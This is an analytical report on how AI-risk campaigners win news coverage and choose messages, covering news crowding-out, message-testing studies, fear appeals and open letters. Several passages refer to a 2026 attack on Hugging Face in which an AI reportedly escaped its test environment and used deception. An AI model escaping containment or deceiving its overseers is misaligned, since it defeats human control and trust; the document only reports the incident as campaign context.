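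The effect of coverage depends on the disaster. For the average one, Eisensee and Strömberg think that coverage raises the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points, because television doesn't change whether most disasters get relief. For a disaster that makes the news only when little else is happening, the estimate is close to 70 points, with a standard error of 25. If the same is true of AI, competing news matters most for moderately newsworthy stories, which probably include most of what campaigners produce, and least for enormous incidents and minor reports that no editor would run.

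The kind of event matters even more than the timing. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage has to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar skew in a much newer dataset of 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received more attention across borders than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Slow harms from AI, such as a gradual loss of jobs or of human control, would presumably also get less coverage.

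Foreign disaster relief differs greatly from AI regulation. An ambassador can release relief money with a signature, whereas a law needs a majority and usually takes years. Eisensee and Strömberg expect the media to influence foreign policy more than domestic policy, because people know more about domestic matters from their own lives. They also studied a period when three or four networks dominated American news. People who read news on their phones aren't limited to a half-hour broadcast, though the tweets from 2020 suggest that their attention is still limited.

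### Governments that choose a busy day

Politicians may be able to avoid attention by acting when other news dominates coverage. *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) looked for this in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, combining daily records of attacks by both sides with evening news content from the main American networks. Israeli attacks were more likely when other important events were going to dominate American news the next day. The study found no such pattern for Palestinian attacks.

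The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, because it appeared only where planners could have produced it. It held for events that people could foresee, which planners could take into account when choosing a date. It also held only for attacks that risked civilian casualties and that the army could postpone without losing much. FREE Policy Brief (2017), a summary of the research, quotes a description of the army planning helicopter operations for after dark so that photographers can't easily record them. The quotation is about cameras rather than the news calendar, but it shows that the planners thought about coverage.

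Djourelova and Durante (2021) found a similar pattern in four decades of executive orders, the directives that American presidents can issue without Congress. Presidents were more likely to sign them the day before other important stories dominated the news. This happened only when the president's opponents controlled at least part of Congress, which made criticism of the order more likely. The effect came from the orders most likely to attract bad publicity. In a column for VoxEU, an economics site, Djourelova and Durante conclude that strategic timing can weaken the press as a watchdog even when it is not politically biased.

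The finding is directly relevant to AI, since President Trump revoked Biden's AI rules by executive order. A government that wants to weaken AI regulation has a reason to act just before an election, a summit or a major sporting event, and groups that oppose the change would benefit from having staff working on those days. The incentive is weaker when one party controls both the presidency and Congress. It is also weaker when few people would object to the change, because the government then has no need to hide it.

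### The extinction statement in May 2023

In May 2023 several hundred AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CNN's "Reliable Sources" newsletter criticised news organisations for treating the statement as "just another headline" and said that some major ones did not feature an article about it on their homepages. It compared this with the first weeks of 2020, when newsrooms reported that a virus was spreading across the world without conveying that it might upend their readers' lives.

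This is a journalist's impression, and the newsletter gives no count of articles or homepages. Even if the impression is right, it's unclear whether other news was the cause. The newsletter doesn't name a story that took the space, and suggests instead that people find it hard to believe a science-fiction apocalypse could be real and prefer not to think about unpleasant facts.

The calendar gives some support to this explanation. Eisensee and Strömberg found that American television news had a lull in May and June and was busier in September and November, so late May would usually be a good time to publish. That particular week was busier than usual, though, because Congress was about to vote on the federal debt ceiling. Repetition may also have hurt. The newsletter describes the statement as one more in a series of warnings over recent months, and a statement with no new evidence gives reporters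 very little to write about on the second day. The disasters Eisensee and Strömberg studied also got brief coverage, with 85% of those that made the news appearing on only one day.

### Wars, scandals and product launches

Other news can crowd out coverage of AI risk in two ways, which call for different responses. A war, an election or a scandal takes space from all AI coverage. News about a new model or an AI company's share price keeps AI in the headlines, but it occupies reporters who might have written about AI's dangers.

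The war in Iran was the most obvious rival for attention in 2026. It came first in Emerson's September poll, but AI regulation was not far below it, so the war clearly had not made voters forget about AI. A poll cannot measure how much coverage AI lost, but researchers could estimate that by repeating Eisensee and Strömberg's method and comparing coverage of similar AI stories on days with a lot of war news and days with little.

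An AI safety report had to compete with product news in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. Two days later a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first *International AI Safety Report*, the product of more than a year's work for some 30 governments. That week the press was mostly interested in what DeepSeek meant for chips, costs and China. Bengio made use of this interest by telling the *Guardian* that a closer race was usually bad for safety. The timing alone is not enough to tell whether the DeepSeek news gained or lost the report readers overall.

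Product news already had a large share of AI coverage in 2018. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a study from that year by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which he directed when he wrote the piece. The study found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources in them came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Canadian researchers similarly found that AI was mostly covered as business news.

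A launch can also help campaigners. ChatGPT's, the biggest of all, brought many more articles about AI's dangers. A launch probably crowds out risk stories on the day, when reporters are busy testing the product, but leads to more of them over the following months. A policy paper published on the morning of a major release seems unlikely to get much coverage, but the same paper published a fortnight later may have more readers than it would have had without the release.

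### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Campaigners on existential risk are also accused of crowding out attention to AI's present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this accusation forcefully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making. Twentieth-century industries, especially tobacco, defended themselves against awkward evidence by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies have a new strategy of directing attention to a future catastrophe, which makes today's harms look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to control what they have built.

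Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium, which none of the executives among them then observed. By September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the language of the extinction statement, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months after that, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

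The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the warnings caused the retreat. Companies were also lobbying European governments about costs and competitiveness, which would be enough to explain a weaker Act. The EU still adopted the Act in 2024, a year after the warnings, and included rules on present harms. Kayser-Bril's point about motive is a separate matter, because an executive's sincerity doesn't determine whether his warning distracts people from deepfakes.

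Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, tested whether headlines about AI catastrophe make readers less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and published their analysis plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about how much various risks concerned them. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

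Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is strong evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make the public care less about bias or misinformation. It was large and randomized, and it agrees with the pandemic studies, in which a new worry did not replace an old one. But those studies also found that attention shifted even when worry did not, and a questionnaire that asks about each risk in turn can't detect such a shift because it draws participants' attention to every risk. Participants can also rate every risk as serious, whereas an editor with one slot has to choose between an article about extinction and one about a welfare algorithm, and a committee chair with one free afternoon has to make a similar choice. Kayser-Bril's complaint is mainly about people in these positions, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Their experiment also could not reproduce the effect of years of coverage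 by showing participants a few headlines in one sitting.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used a language model to sort the negative effects they described into categories of risk. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common category overall. Left-leaning US outlets favoured that category, while right-leaning ones favoured malicious use of AI. Swedish opinion pages also leaned towards short-term risk. These findings contradict the strongest version of the complaint, that the risk of extinction took over the news.

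Extinction warnings could still have taken some space from coverage of present harms. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, which are more common at the elite newspapers that politicians read. Even a complete count would not show what the press would have covered without the warnings. A better test would follow the design of the disaster study. Researchers would find days when an extinction warning made headlines for reasons unrelated to present harms, then check whether stories about discrimination or deepfakes became rarer in the days that followed. They could do the same with committee hearings. Until somebody does this, it is fair to tell critics that the public isn't distracted, but there isn't enough evidence to say the same of legislators.

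### Choices for a campaign

The easiest response to crowding out is to choose the publication date carefully. A campaign that controls its timing can avoid elections, summits and the Olympics. Early summer is also a better time than autumn, if the seasonal pattern of American television up to 2002 still holds. The 2028 summer Games are in Los Angeles, in a presidential election year, so American campaigners may find that whole summer difficult. Good timing probably raises the chance of coverage by only a few percentage points, for a story that was already close to newsworthy. That is enough reason to move a date when waiting does no harm, but not to delay a warning about an urgent danger. Campaigns can't plan around an unexpected war, so it helps to have a release that can wait a week.

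Most stories last a day, so a campaign that wants to stay in the news needs a supply of them. The reception of the 2023 statement suggests that repeating the same warning won't be enough. The campaign needs something new to report each time, such as a test result, a court case, a vote or a defector. A group with ten findings might do better to publish them over ten months than in one long report, though it would lose whatever authority a single large report has.

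Smaller arenas have their own carrying capacities, so a war that fills the front page of a national newspaper does not fill a trade magazine for insurers or hospital managers, and a local paper still has to cover the planning meeting about a data centre. The audiences are small, but they may include the people a campaign needs, because legislators care about the opinions of employers and newspapers in their own districts. Stories can also move from these outlets to larger ones if Hilgartner and Bosk are right about feedback between arenas. The evidence for all this is much thinner than the evidence for timing, and it rests mainly on their model.

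A campaign can also link its issue to the dominant story, as Bengio did with DeepSeek. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, although they had expected that journalists might tire of disasters. Coverage of a dominant story seems to make coverage of similar stories more likely. During a war, a group concerned about loss of control could talk about autonomous weapons, and during an economic slump about automation. The connection has to be real, or reporters will ignore it. The campaign also gives up some control over how its subject is understood, and people who learn about AI as an issue in the war may lose interest when the war ends.

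## Choosing which risk to talk about

A campaign that gets news coverage has to choose which AI risk to talk about. AI could threaten jobs, children, national security or the survival of humanity, and a placard or a short article has room for about one of these. The choice affects how many people respond and what kind of law they ask for. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns should lead with jobs and children, even when extinction worries the campaigners most. The paper has some good evidence for this, though less than its abstract suggests. A firm that ran focus groups in the summer of 2026 found a way to make catastrophic risk persuasive too.

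### What a campaign gains and gives up

Many supporters of a pause fear extinction, and it is the danger that most clearly justifies a halt to frontier AI. Cheating in exams, for example, would not be reason enough to stop an industry. Extinction also threatens everyone, so it is not the concern of any one party or class. But a campaign that leads with it has to convince people that something unprecedented could happen, and has no victim for them to sympathise with.

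A smaller claim is that people may lose control of an AI system, becoming unable to correct it or switch it off. Minor versions have already happened, so a campaigner can cite the attack on Hugging Face instead of a thought experiment. The claim also supports rules on testing, incident reports and emergency shutdown. But companies can promise to fix each fault as it appears, and the campaigner still has to explain how a misbehaving program could one day cause a catastrophe.

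Misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, has a familiar kind of villain and ranges from fraud to biological weapons. Messages about misuse may reach people whom other messages about AI miss. In a test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. However, focusing on misuse draws attention to the criminal rather than the company that built the AI, so a legislature can respond with longer prison sentences without regulating how AI systems are designed.

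In a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. But in focus groups, people rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. A campaign about jobs can therefore win wide agreement without creating much demand for a law. The laws people do ask for may concern retraining or income support, which have little to do with how companies build AI.

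Children's safety appeals to voters of both American parties, and campaigners can often name a victim, such as Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit and heavy press coverage of chatbots in 2025. Few legislators want to vote against protecting children. But they can vote for a modest measure, like an age limit or parental controls, and then treat AI as a problem they have dealt with.

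### The test behind the advice

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Their co-authors come from the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They wrote the paper to help build public pressure for regulation, and they do not regard extinction as a fantasy. In a footnote they say that early warnings of mortal danger prompted them to act, but such warnings seem to have moved few other people.

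On 20 and 21 October 2025, researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States to find which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The test used maximum difference scaling, in which a respondent sees four messages and picks the most and the least compelling. Each respondent did this 15 times with four messages chosen at random, and so saw each message about three times on average. This technique prevents people from rating everything highly, as they can on an ordinary scale.

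Respondents found messages about jobs most persuasive, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive more often than as most persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children had similar scores, which suggests that the theme works however a campaigner words it. One message, about a person who had found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning that respondents picked the other two messages as most and least persuasive about equally often.

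The effect of that one message is also a reason for caution about existential risk's last place, since that score too rests on only three wordings. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it came last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A more serious limitation is that respondents only chose between messages and did not have to sign or send anything. The choices were also relative, so someone who found all four messages persuasive still had to call one the least compelling. The test is therefore good evidence that Americans prefer these messages about jobs and children to these messages about extinction, but it cannot show whether an extinction message moves people more than no message at all.

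Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two groups as the easiest to mobilise. They identified these groups in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. The survey used 15 questions about AI and the world in general to sort respondents into 20 segments.

- Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people in the five countries, are educated and politically active. They use AI eagerly, but most have mid-level office jobs, and they are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
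- World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million, are somewhat older, more affluent and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. They worry more about future generations than about their own jobs.

These segments come from the June survey rather than the October message test. They are useful for identifying people who worry about AI and tend to be politically active, but they do not prove that messages about jobs or children would influence them. A message about losing one's own job seems especially unsuitable for the World Guardians, who feel fairly secure at work and include existential risk among their wider concerns.

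### Why extinction might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to messages about extinction. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause anxiety, and people respond by dismissing the message or clinging to their existing beliefs. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every four months is eight times as large after a year, but most people guess far less, so a forecast that depends on AI speeding up its own development sounds absurd to them. The third is the lack of personal reference points. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people remember and engage with information they can relate to their own lives.

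All three effects have support in other fields, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in AI. Their own results count somewhat against the first effect, that reminders of death put people off. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality and mental health, and the stories about children that affected focus groups most were also about death.

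The lack of reference points is a better explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though it was also about the end of civilisation, because its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If this is right, the scale of the danger hinders AI campaigners less than the lack of anything people can compare it with, and a real incident could partly provide that comparison.

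### Other experiments

Social Change Lab carried out the main British test. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, said it wanted to find out why widespread worry about AI does not turn into activism, and to give AI safety campaigners and their funders evidence they could use immediately. The resulting randomised trial, published in March 2026, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index of 0 to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index appears to be relative to the strongest theme, so 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which suggests at least some of the willingness was genuine.

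Extinction came last in both countries, but the most effective themes differed, perhaps partly because Trippenbach and colleagues tested no environmental messages. The finding that jobs and children work best is limited to the six themes tested in the United States.

The British trial also shows why a campaign should not choose its theme by asking what frightens people most. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern in Social Change Lab's research, and concluded from this that it was the most likely cause of protest. But people were most willing to act on environmental harm. This may be because residents can object to a data centre at a planning meeting, whereas few people have any say in how the military uses drones.

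Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, examined wording rather than themes. Campaigners often write that an AI system "thinks" or "wants" something, and critics say that such language inflates fears and expectations. Between January and May 2026, Americans recruited online answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like descriptions. Of 900 responses, the researchers kept the 815 from people who passed a reading test. The human-like language made almost no difference to opinions about who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace workers or whether people might lose control of it.

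A separate "Doomsday" group of 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which warned that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a change than no change, so these values are very strong evidence that answers changed, but they don't measure how large the change was. The results on loss of control were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop in confidence.

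Frightening articles could still hurt a campaign for compulsory testing. If they persuade readers that tests don't work, those readers may see less point in a law that requires testing. Or they might conclude that only a halt to AI development would be enough, which would suit Pause AI UK but not a group trying to pass a testing bill. The experiment did not measure which conclusion readers drew.

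How a campaigner tells a story also matters. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one of several stories about AI risks. All the stories increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories that gave statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. A campaign about loss of control can therefore be made more vivid by describing what happened to one company on one weekend, while quoting unemployment forecasts can make a campaign about jobs less vivid.

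### Two tests in which catastrophe did well

In a pilot experiment by Noah C. Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, including 21% who said "much more", and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The result is encouraging for campaigners, but the evidence is weak because participants estimated their own change, and someone who has just read a warning may feel that "more concerned" is the expected answer.

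Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is more informative, because it describes a message about catastrophe that failed and a revised one that worked. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part. Engagious, a research firm, held two rounds, in late July and in August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script justified worry about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies and have warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

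The second script replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, including how the AI escaped its test environment and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" among liberals and conservatives, and says that what had sounded like conjecture in July now sounded real.

The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to Hugging Face and then to future dangers, and ended with specific laws. Engagious had expected the everyday concerns to make the catastrophic ones more credible, but found that they were not enough without a real example.

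Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as adding an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The incident may therefore not explain all of the improvement. But the improvement is what one would expect if people had previously lacked a reference point. The main tests in which extinction came last took place before July 2026, so they ought to be repeated.

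### Fear needs something to do

Health campaigners have argued for decades about whether frightening people helps. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, by the communication researcher Kim Witte (1992), offered an explanation of why fear sometimes leads to action and sometimes to denial. In her model, a person who receives a warning makes two judgements, one after the other.

1. The person judges the threat: how severe it is, and how likely it is to affect them. If either seems low, they ignore the message.
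2. If the threat seems real, they become afraid and judge what Witte calls efficacy: whether the recommended action would work, and whether they are able to take it.

If people believe they can act effectively against a threat, they try to control the danger, for example by getting a vaccine. If they don't, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the problem or resenting whoever raised it.

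Many extinction messages do badly by this standard because they describe the most severe threat imaginable without giving an office worker anything obvious to do about it. If Trippenbach and colleagues' first barrier explains the failure, the problem is death itself, and a campaign against extinction can't avoid that subject. Under Witte's model, the problem may instead be the lack of a remedy, which a campaign could fix by offering one. Researchers could compare the two explanations by giving people the same extinction warning with and without a believable action to take.

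*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers with 27,372 participants. Fear appeals had an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, so the average person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 (about 67%) for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 (about 58%) for those that didn't.

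These results support Witte on the value of telling people what to do, but not her expectation that fear without efficacy will backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which it did. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a less encouraging conclusion from a much smaller set of experiments, which varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In those experiments, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

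Most of this research concerns health, where people act to protect themselves. Someone who stops smoking gets most of the benefit, but someone who calls a legislator about AI knows that one call will change almost nothing, so the effects are probably smaller for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones, which suggests that it is better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them as members for years.

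Engagious' script followed the structure that Witte's model recommends, describing the danger and then proposing six measures, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than the idea of "more regulation". Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them. In Witte's terms, they believed in the threat but doubted the remedy. A campaign with this audience should probably spend less time on the danger and more on who will inspect companies and what happens to those that break the rules.

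### Whether everyday harms lead to the right laws

The main objection to leading with jobs or children is that the campaign may win and still get a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that a law prompted by one risk can help with others. Public pressure after a scandal about chatbots and teenagers can lead legislators to introduce safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators can later use the same powers against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues take environmental policy as their model, because separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became one agenda.

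They do not claim this will happen by itself, and concede that reform could stop at age restrictions or content warnings. Social Change Lab raised a similar concern in Waging Nonviolence (2025), observing that campaigns against particular AI harms had stayed "disparate and localized". For example, San Francisco and some other cities banned facial recognition, but this did not lead to a broader movement on AI.

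Spillover seems more likely from campaigns about children than from campaigns about jobs. None of the four measures would prevent a layoff, whereas a law on chatbots and children at least gives an official some authority over AI companies. Downs observed that agencies tend to outlast the alarm that created them. But a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm reveals little about whether it could help to build a weapon, and a law on consumer products may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A campaign counting on spillover should therefore check which models the draft bill covers and whether the regulator can add new kinds of test without a new law.

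Other critics want campaigns to drop extinction because they think the danger is imaginary. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that 60 years of research had produced none of the developments that would lead to a catastrophe, such as AI that improves itself or strategically pursues its own aims, while unemployment and surveillance were already doing harm. The claim that none had appeared was easier to defend before the Hugging Face attack, although that attack was very far from a threat to humanity. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied to an earlier version of the argument, a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk, and argued that the larger a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. That is a good reason for governments to study extinction risk, but it doesn't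 mean that campaigns should talk about it.

### Message testing and propaganda

Campaigners who choose a message for its effect may not believe it. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) criticises what he calls the anti-AI coalition for this. He deeply disagrees with people who fear extinction but respects them if they are sincere. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find which messages turn people against AI, and he warns readers to expect a flood of messages about warfare and the environment because a British study found that these work. He draws a parallel with nuclear power, saying that oil companies spent years encouraging fear of it and that the resulting restrictions led to millions of deaths from air pollution.

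Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, had made a similar charge earlier. According to a summary in Ben's Bites, she accused the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory of testing messages to spread panic about extinction. The groups had found, for example, that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats. When Social Change Lab's results came out, her newsletter, as listed in Reletter's *AI Panic*, described them as part of a shift in "AI doomers' messaging" after the extinction narrative had failed. Campaigners could fairly complain that she criticises them both for talking about extinction and for moving away from it.

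A message chosen by testing can still be true. Political parties and advertisers test messages routinely, and a group with several honest worries has to put one of them first. Ng himself says that warfare, jobs, children and the environment all deserve serious attention. His better point is to ask whether a group holds a stable position or just promotes whatever will sway the public at the moment. Suppose a group's tests show that the water use of data centres wins the most signatures, but the group privately thinks the water use is trivial. If it campaigns on water anyway, it misleads people even if all its figures are correct. Groups have an incentive to do this, because environmental harm came top in the British trial and Ng argues that the public already believes data centres are much worse for the environment than they are.

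Leaving out one's main worry is a milder case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were paying for online videos that did not always mention the direst forecasts. Some were about how to measure AI's progress, or about existing systems that had behaved unexpectedly. Viewers learn something true from such videos. But industry-backed super PACs already call the AI safety community "doomers", and they could present the omission as concealment once they found out who had paid.

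Trippenbach and colleagues describe their strategy openly in a published paper, but a parent who signs a petition about chatbots is unlikely to have read it. If the resulting law protects children as promised, the parent has little cause for complaint, even if some of the organisers cared more about extinction. Telling the parent about that concern would be safer still. Engagious' script covered children and catastrophe within a few minutes of each other and, according to the firm, persuaded both liberals and conservatives, so a campaign may not lose much by admitting to both worries.

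## Letters, books, videos and protests

AI campaigners have mostly delivered their messages through open letters, books, online videos and protests, which reach different people and require different things of them.

| Channel | Main audience | What it asks of people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Journalists, officials and the signatories' colleagues | A signature | Recruiting prominent signatories |
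| Book or long scenario | People already curious about AI, reviewers, some politicians | Several hours of reading | Months or years of writing |
| Sponsored video | The creator's existing viewers | A few minutes | The creator's fee |
| Protest | Passers-by, staff in nearby offices, people who see it on the news | A day, and sometimes the risk of arrest | Organisers' time |

The channels that reach the most people usually require the least effort from them. A politician trying to gauge how many people would change their vote over AI therefore learns very little from a million video views, and somewhat more from a few hundred people who spent a Saturday protesting.

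Letters, books, videos and protests are all cheap by the standards of American politics. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, according to a summary of the group's own review, *One year of PauseAI UK*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, plans to spend $100,000 a month on online creators. By comparison, Leading the Future, the AI industry's network of super PACs, started with more than $100 million.

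### Four open letters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the first of the well-known letters on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, FLI asked for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause did not mean stopping all AI research or withdrawing products already on the market. Six months later the letter had more than 30,000 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

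No company paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom". Musk announced his own AI company that July. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, and lists later events such as hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The institute has an interest in this account, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 would probably have led to some of those meetings without the letter.

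The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another US non-profit, published the extinction statement in May 2023. It stated that reducing the risk of extinction should be "a global priority", but made no demand. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among them. The presence of executives made some people suspicious. The headline of Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy.

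In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) demanded much more than a six-month pause. Its new statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outsmart humans, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon. The total passed 15,000 the same day, according to FLI, and later 50,000. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. News organisations from Fox News to the *Guardian* covered the statement. Just over a year later, protesters were still asking governments to negotiate such a ban.

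The fourth letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch, all employed by companies that develop frontier AI, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by early August. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

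OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* called it the most important open letter in years, partly because he had not been sure it was possible to get so much support inside the companies. The US government seems to have been less receptive. Michaël Trazzi, who organises protests in San Francisco, said in September that industry leaders had asked the government for regulation and that it had rebuffed them. Trazzi is not a neutral source, but he does not usually make excuses for AI companies.

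### What broad wording gains and loses

The number of signatures on each letter mostly reflects whom the organisers wanted to sign. FLI collected signatures for the pause letter from the general public, CAIS looked for experts and well-known figures for the extinction statement, and "Pacing the Frontier" was for employees of a handful of companies. The totals don't show that vaguer letters collect more signatures, since the pause letter made a precise request and had more than 30,000 signatories within six months, whereas the extinction statement made no request and started with a few hundred.

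How broadly a statement is worded affects who signs it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing. None of them signed the call for a prohibition or the pause letter, which asked their companies to stop some of their work. Amodei did sign the 2026 letter, which allowed a company to support new tools for slowing down without slowing down itself. An organiser who wants the heads of AI companies to sign will therefore probably have to leave out anything that binds them.

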